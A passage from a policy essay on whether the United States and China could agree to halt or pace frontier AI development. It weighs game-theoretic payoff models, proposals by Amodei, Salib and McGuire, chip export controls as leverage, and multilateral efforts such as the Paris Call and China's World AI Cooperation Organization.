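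Each government also has to consider whether the other will cheat. A country that halts while the other cheats gets 1 if inspectors notice and 0 if they don't, an average of *p*. If it cheats too, it gets 1. Halting is therefore better only if the probability that the other country will comply is greater than (1 − *p*)/(2*p*). When inspectors catch 40% of cheats, a government has to be more than 75% confident that its rival will comply. When they catch 80%, it has to be more than 12.5% confident. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal on pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. In this game a deal also requires some trust, but good inspectors greatly reduce how much.

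### When even the winner expects disaster

The payoff of 4 assumes that the winner of the race benefits from winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that supporters of a race can't consistently assume this. Those supporters expect superintelligence to overpower any army, even one with nuclear weapons. If they are right, a country that lost control of its own system would be as helpless against it as its enemies. A rival might also go to war to stop the project, and if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

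Katzke and Futerman therefore use different payoffs: 10 each if both countries halt, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for halting alone. Neither country would gain by cheating if the other halted, even without inspectors. But each would still race if it expected the other to. With these numbers, a government should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival will halt is greater than one in nine.

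A country could fear superintelligence and still build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10% would reverse their decision.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much fear a halt requires. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their game, a country that races improves its chance of winning but has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They call the cost of catastrophe *C* and measure it against the benefit of a safe win, so *C* = 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. A country halts alongside a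 rival that also halts once:

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *P* is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner takes all. The last variable, *σ*, measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and who could build it. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, this formula and a similar one for a rival that races give the following thresholds:

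| Country | Halts if its rival halts | Halts even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | *C* of 1.6 or more | *C* of 8.9 or more |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Always | *C* of 1.0 or more |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | *C* of 3.7 or more | *C* of 16.8 or more |

If *C* is 2, two equal rivals can agree to halt, provided each trusts the other. But if one is far ahead, the leader halts and the other races, because the one behind can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader waits. A wider American lead could therefore make China less willing to halt.

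The game leaves out inspections, threats and compensation. In it, a country that halts can also still win later, so the choice resembles pacing AI development more than halting it for decades. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

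The two governments may also disagree about what they stand to gain or lose from superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that Chinese leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence and were more interested in putting AI into robots, drones and factories. If so, they would see less to gain from it and less to fear. China's 2026 safety framework covers models that improve themselves, so official views may be changing. In Washington, AI companies have encouraged the belief that winning the race matters more than anything else, partly to avoid regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

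### Amodei: slow down within the American lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes starting without China. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. These steps would not halt training, but Amodei hopes they would allow an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

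An Anthropic co-founder would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, and he would try to increase that lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the United States to keep its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad or training models on the outputs of American ones. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits.

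His proposed agreements with China would become more ambitious over time. The first would ban AI assistance with biological weapons, and others would require tests of powerful models before release. Later the two countries might agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A full pause would come last, and he considers it unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

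Amodei compares the speed limit to the arms talks that froze American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can see from outside how fast AI is improving itself. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic has since adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period would be much easier to check than a rate of improvement, because inspectors inside a company could use its logs to see when it first used the model.

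The plan's main advantage is that the United States can start alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by training on American models' outputs, and probably more by buying datasets later at lower prices. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Slowing down alone would therefore probably have a considerable benefit, but a lead of about a year could not make up for a halt of several years.

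Amodei's timetable is harder to defend. He warns about swarms of AI agents in the next six to 12 months, but his plan could take three to five years to create the conditions for serious limits. The plan also offers China little beyond a lower risk of disaster. In November, Amodei again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also described stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, so his plan is at best an indirect route to a halt.

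### Salib: threaten China to get a mutual deal

A halt that froze the current ranking would leave China second for as long as the agreement lasted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. In the words of the subtitle, the United States would "trade throttling for pacing".

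The payoffs from the first game show how a threat could work. Suppose throttling lowers China's payoff by 2 points whenever it races. Racing alone would now give China 2 instead of 4, and racing against the United States would give it −1 instead of 1. China would do better by halting, whatever the United States did. But the United States would then do best by racing alone, leaving China with nothing. Chinese leaders would expect this, so the threat needs to come with an equally believable American promise to halt.

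The threat also has to be believable, and a threat to restrict trade in general may not be. In spring 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. In May they agreed to cut them to 30% and 10% for 90 days, according to TerraDaily. Guida, Desrochers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the US and China pulled back from the edge*, interpreted the deal as an admission that fully separating the two economies would hurt both countries too much. China can also withhold rare earths, metals that American companies need for missiles, drones and other high-tech products. American data centres rely on many Chinese components too, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A trade war meant to slow Chinese AI could therefore slow American AI as well.

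The two governments have bargained over technology before. In their truce of October 2025, China deferred export controls on five rare earth metals and the United States reduced its overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, The Express Tribune reported. Both also suspended new controls on technology exports, but neither had to stop developing any technology. CSIS's *From Tariffs to Tech Power* expected Beijing to stall in trade talks over anything it considered vital to its technological independence, and it surely considers AI vital.

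### McGuire: narrow talks and maximum pressure

A threat to restrict chips would be more precise, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would restrict them whatever China said. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, argues that China uses safety talks to seek American technology. He says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He wants the United States to limit any dialogue to safety and refuse to discuss export controls there, while closing every loophole in those controls.

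McGuire estimates that this could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in return for modest limits on the United States. It would also comply, because it would expect American AI to detect cheating and Washington to retaliate.

This is almost the opposite of what happens in Roussel and colleagues' game, where a laggard becomes more willing to gamble as it falls further behind, partly because their game has no punishment for racing. McGuire's plan depends on a believable threat of punishment, but China has nuclear weapons and can retaliate.

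The plan could also make the United States less willing to sign. A president who thinks the winner takes everything has little reason to accept limits when his country is two years ahead. McGuire would have to persuade Washington to use its lead to negotiate a deal at the time when winning looked easiest.

Chinese officials may be especially unwilling to negotiate from weakness. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists believe concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a similar view in Beijing, where a Chinese counterpart responded to a mention of American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons by saying, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

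### Whether chip controls are leverage or an obstacle

The United States can use export controls as a bargaining tool only if it is willing to relax them in return. Amodei and McGuire both want to keep them while negotiating, so China could not earn relief by agreeing to a halt. Fear of the controls might still bring China into talks.

China depends on American technology. McGuire estimates that in 2026 it will make about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms. Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting American chips abroad. After the administration tightened its chip controls in November 2026, ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese companies might soon lose this access.

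Rented computing is a better bargaining tool than chip sales. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip to China, the United States can't get it back, but it can end a rental within hours. The United States could therefore let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres that admit inspectors, and end the rentals if China broke the agreement.

The Pax Silica declaration could strengthen the American position more slowly. The United States signed it with Japan, South Korea and several other partners in December 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. If they succeed, China's threat to withhold rare earths will weaken. But mines and refineries take years to build, and China will keep this leverage in the meantime. Chinese officials who already think the United States uses safety as an excuse to hold China back could easily see the group as more evidence of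 this.

Beijing has responded to American restrictions with rare earth controls and a push for self-sufficiency. Trump has been willing to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry, according to NDTV. An American offer of chips will be worth less as Chinese chipmakers improve, but that could take a long time. Astral Codex Ten says Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

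Both governments may therefore prefer to wait. McGuire thinks tighter controls will strengthen the American position, while The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has reason to wait because it is building power plants much faster than the United States. Only one of them can be ahead in five years, but as long as each expects to be, neither will want to freeze its current position.

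The Trump administration has also weakened its bargaining position by selling access to chips. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and that by December it had approved the more capable H200. China did not have to promise anything about AI safety in return. Its negotiators might reasonably expect to get more chips later without accepting a halt.

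### What Washington could offer instead

More H200 chips would be a poor offer to China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return for these chips and that China didn't want them. Tariff cuts would be more welcome. After the May 2026 summit, the two governments began working on a trade package covering about $30 billion in "non-sensitive" goods, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Similar concessions could help finish a deal, but China is unlikely to give up the chance to lead in AI in exchange for them.

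The United States could address a deeper fear by promising never to use AI to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes in Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about an AI race, often required an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This is the impression of the researchers who run the game, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Beijing would have little reason to believe the American promise if the United States kept building the means to break it. A halt on both sides would make the promise more convincing.

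The most valuable concession may be on the level at which AI development stops. Negotiators could set the limit at the ability of the best American models on the day the halt began. American companies would have to stop improving their models immediately, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. China would then no longer be second in models, which would answer Salib's objection. The United States would lose that lead but keep its advantage in chips. Trump would find this hard to defend at home, although it would prevent China from overtaking the United States.

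A limit on new data centres would be simpler. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of capacity they may add. The limit would be crude, because companies could still improve their methods and use existing chips for training. But each government could monitor the other's largest building projects by satellite, and neither would have to reveal its code. The blog also suggests that Trump could transform his legacy as Richard Nixon did by going to China. A president's personal interests can differ from his country's, and Trump might value a historic deal more than his advisers do.

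### Whether a serious accident would help

McGuire also considers waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but rejects this because it risks a terrible disaster. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before 1962, but agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within a year of the crisis. This overstates the contrast, because both countries had informally paused nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. Still, the crisis probably made both leaders more willing to sign.

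Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect a similar shock. In Shapira's October 2026 interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagined a rogue AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and causing two million deaths. He expects Trump would then deal with Xi directly, because a treaty would need Senate approval. The brothers want the United States to start preparing ways to enforce a deal, because it could not yet be confident that China had really stopped.

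Such an accident would probably increase *C*, which measures how bad both governments think losing control would be. In Roussel and colleagues' game, raising *C* from 1 to 2 would be enough to allow a halt between equal rivals. But the accident could also convince both governments that superintelligence is possible. If their uncertainty (*σ*) fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of *C* needed for a halt would rise from about 0.8 to 1.6. Leaders would therefore be more willing to halt if they mainly learned that AI is dangerous, but they might race harder if the main lesson they took was that it is powerful.

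Both reactions followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union signed the two agreements but also expanded its intercontinental missile force from a few dozen in 1962 to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is a discouraging precedent too. Within five months, dozens of countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had signed conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. But the Soviet Union kept other reactors of the same type running, and Russia still uses some. An AI disaster could likewise lead to better warnings without a halt.

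Whether an AI accident led to an agreement would depend largely on whom the two governments blamed. If a Chinese company lost control of its own model and people in China died, Xi would have a strong reason to stop similar work. If an American model caused a blackout in Shanghai, Beijing might suspect an attack and speed up its military programmes. If a Chinese open-weight model caused one in Chicago, American officials would probably demand tighter chip controls and stronger American models. The two governments could reduce the risk of such reactions by agreeing now on how to investigate an accident together, because after a deadly one neither is likely to believe the other's account of the cause.

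## Agreements that begin without the United States

China has already joined two international arrangements on AI without the United States. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit statement that Washington refused to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), and in July 2026 it led the founding of an AI organisation in Shanghai. Neither obliges China to hold back an AI system. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists wider access to AI, jobs and the environment among the Paris signatories' priorities. It is much less clear whether China would limit its own developers while American companies carried on, or what this would achieve.

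### Four current efforts

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most recent proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight. Nothing in the proposal would give anyone the power to stop an AI system. By the end of the summit, he was asking governments only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end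 of December, so his successor will have to press governments for an answer.

The UN held its first annual dialogue on AI, open to every member country, in Geneva in July 2026. Its 40-expert scientific panel is supposed to act as an "early warning system", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The General Assembly approved the experts over American objections. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", the United Nations reports. Governments don't have to act on the panel's warnings. But Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust each other's experts, so such a panel could eventually help them judge when a halt should begin or end.

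French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November, is more specific. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

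The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control, publish results that are not sensitive, and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also promise to set up ways of interrupting their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a stronger promise, to shut systems down when something goes wrong. The declaration is not binding and sets no shared risk limits at which a company should stop. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, agrees with its contents but expects it to fail without regulators to follow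 it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is the only one of the four that rests on a treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founding members. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries also joined. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not joined. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists international cooperation, wider access to AI and safe, ethical use among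 the organisation's aims. A treaty can create binding duties, but none of these aims requires a member to stop anything.

| Effort | China | United States | What participants have to do | Stopping a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework | Nothing to sign yet | Nothing to sign yet | Nothing yet | Not among the proposed elements |
| UN dialogue and panel | Supports a central UN role | Objected to the panel | Discuss AI and consider evidence | No power to order it |
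| Paris Call | Has not signed | Took part but did not sign | Voluntarily test models and report incidents | Developers promise their own mechanisms |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founder | Not a member | Cooperate on access and governance | Not among the stated aims |

### Preparing for a change in Washington

Some experts want countries other than the United States and China to go first. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes an event where participants discussed a safety authority separate from both. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, argued there that countries like Canada could lose a lot if others used AI unsafely or to dominate them. A group of Canadian legislators wants to go further and have Canada negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on developing superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI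 Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

The best argument for starting now is that the slow work would already be done if Washington changed its mind. Member governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident, train inspectors, register the chips in their own data centres, and find out which verification methods fail. Trump has already changed his position on guardrails once, and the United States will have a new president in January 2029. A serious accident could change US policy sooner. An American government in a hurry could then adopt rules that other countries had already tested.

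A coalition can also deal with American companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government did not, and Macron wants to make market access conditional on accepting its principles. European Union law already lets officials require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. However, a company that lost European customers could keep training models in the United States. To affect training, governments would have to limit market access to companies that let inspectors see how they develop their models. Such a condition could be expensive for Europe, because Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

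Trade pressure has helped bring the United States into a treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States, and its members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. American chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because they stood to lose sales. The Senate approved it five days before the deadline. But the United States had helped write the treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons, so supporters needed only a little more pressure to win.

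### Influence through the chip supply

A few countries could apply stronger pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has signed the Paris Call. Global News also counts Japan, a major supplier of chipmaking equipment, among the call's first supporters, though Stanciuc does not list it as a signatory. If these suppliers sold only to companies that accepted inspections, American developers could not easily buy elsewhere.

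They are unlikely to try this against Washington's wishes. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military support, and Taiwan would be especially reluctant to cut off its protector to enforce an agreement with Beijing. Japan and South Korea also belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. ASML's machines contain important American parts, which Washington could withhold in retaliation.

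An embargo would also be slow to work, because American companies would keep the chips they have and could do more with them each year as training methods improved. The suppliers could contribute more by recording where new chips go, which would prepare for a later halt without requiring them to stop selling to anyone.

### What China could achieve by itself

If every country except the United States stopped its large training runs, most of the world's compute and the leading developers would remain outside the agreement. AI would keep advancing, and Chinese companies would fall further behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the worst outcome for China. Chinese leaders would also still face the danger they fear from American AI. The sceptic's first premise is therefore right about a full halt that binds China but not the United States.

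Some restraints narrower than a halt would help whatever Washington did. For example, China could forbid its companies to publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of hacking ability. The companies could still train such models and sell access to them online, where they could cut off a criminal or shut down the service. Dangerous abilities would then spread more slowly, including to people who might attack China.

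This would still reduce the influence China has gained by giving models away. Bessent wants American companies to publish more open models, and if they released equally dangerous ones, most of the benefit would disappear. China might therefore agree only as long as American companies held back similar models. The agreement would then depend on the United States again, but restricting the publication of weights would be a much smaller concession than halting training.

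### Who leads the agreement

The choice of leader affects which countries join. An American president would find it very hard to put American companies under a Shanghai organisation that China founded and that Russia, Iran and Cuba have joined. If China built its inspection system within that organisation, the United States might reject sound methods because of where they came from. Guterres's presence at the signing ceremony is unlikely to reassure officials who already see UN governance as a route for Chinese influence.

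French leadership creates the opposite problem, because it may deter China. In June 2026, Macron said democracies ultimately want to keep authoritarian governments from getting advanced AI, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Governments that sign the Paris Call also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which Beijing would probably dislike. But the declaration remains open to new signatories, and China accepted an earlier Paris summit statement. It might sign this one too, because a voluntary text would give it a say in the tests without restricting its developers.

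A technical agreement with a neutral host would be easier for both the United States and China. Switzerland or Singapore could run test clusters and keep a chip registry while each government decided separately whether to accept limits.

### Whether Washington would join later

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without China or France, which both had nuclear weapons. China called the treaty discriminatory, but both countries joined in 1992 and were allowed to keep their arsenals because they had tested weapons before 1967. India, Israel and Pakistan would have to give up their weapons to join, and they never have. This suggests that the United States would be more likely to join an AI agreement after it began if its companies could keep their existing models, as the MIRI draft treaty allows. But China took 22 years to join, which would be far too slow for AI, and in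 that time it is thought to have given Pakistan a bomb design.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that limited American emissions without also requiring commitments from developing countries such as China, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. It took effect without the United States in 2005. In 2011 Canada announced that it would leave, and its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work without the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Members of an AI halt would be similarly tempted to leave as American companies pulled further ahead.

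The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once its members included industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once Russia joined, the members met that threshold without the United States. A similar rule based on compute would give the United States a veto over an AI agreement, because all other countries together have only 28% of the world's compute.

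One of the main American objections to the Kyoto Protocol was that it did not restrict China. An AI agreement that China had already signed would weaken that objection, and Sacks could no longer say that Beijing had rejected a slowdown. China could avoid halting alone by signing a treaty whose limits on training took effect only once the United States joined, while its rules on registering chips and reporting incidents applied immediately.

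Such a promise would require little of China until Washington accepted, so American officials might dismiss it as propaganda. China could make it more convincing by letting inspectors from countries such as Brazil and Norway into a few of its largest data centres in the meantime. Beijing would reveal information about its computing power without learning anything about America's, but the United States can already find the largest Chinese sites by satellite.
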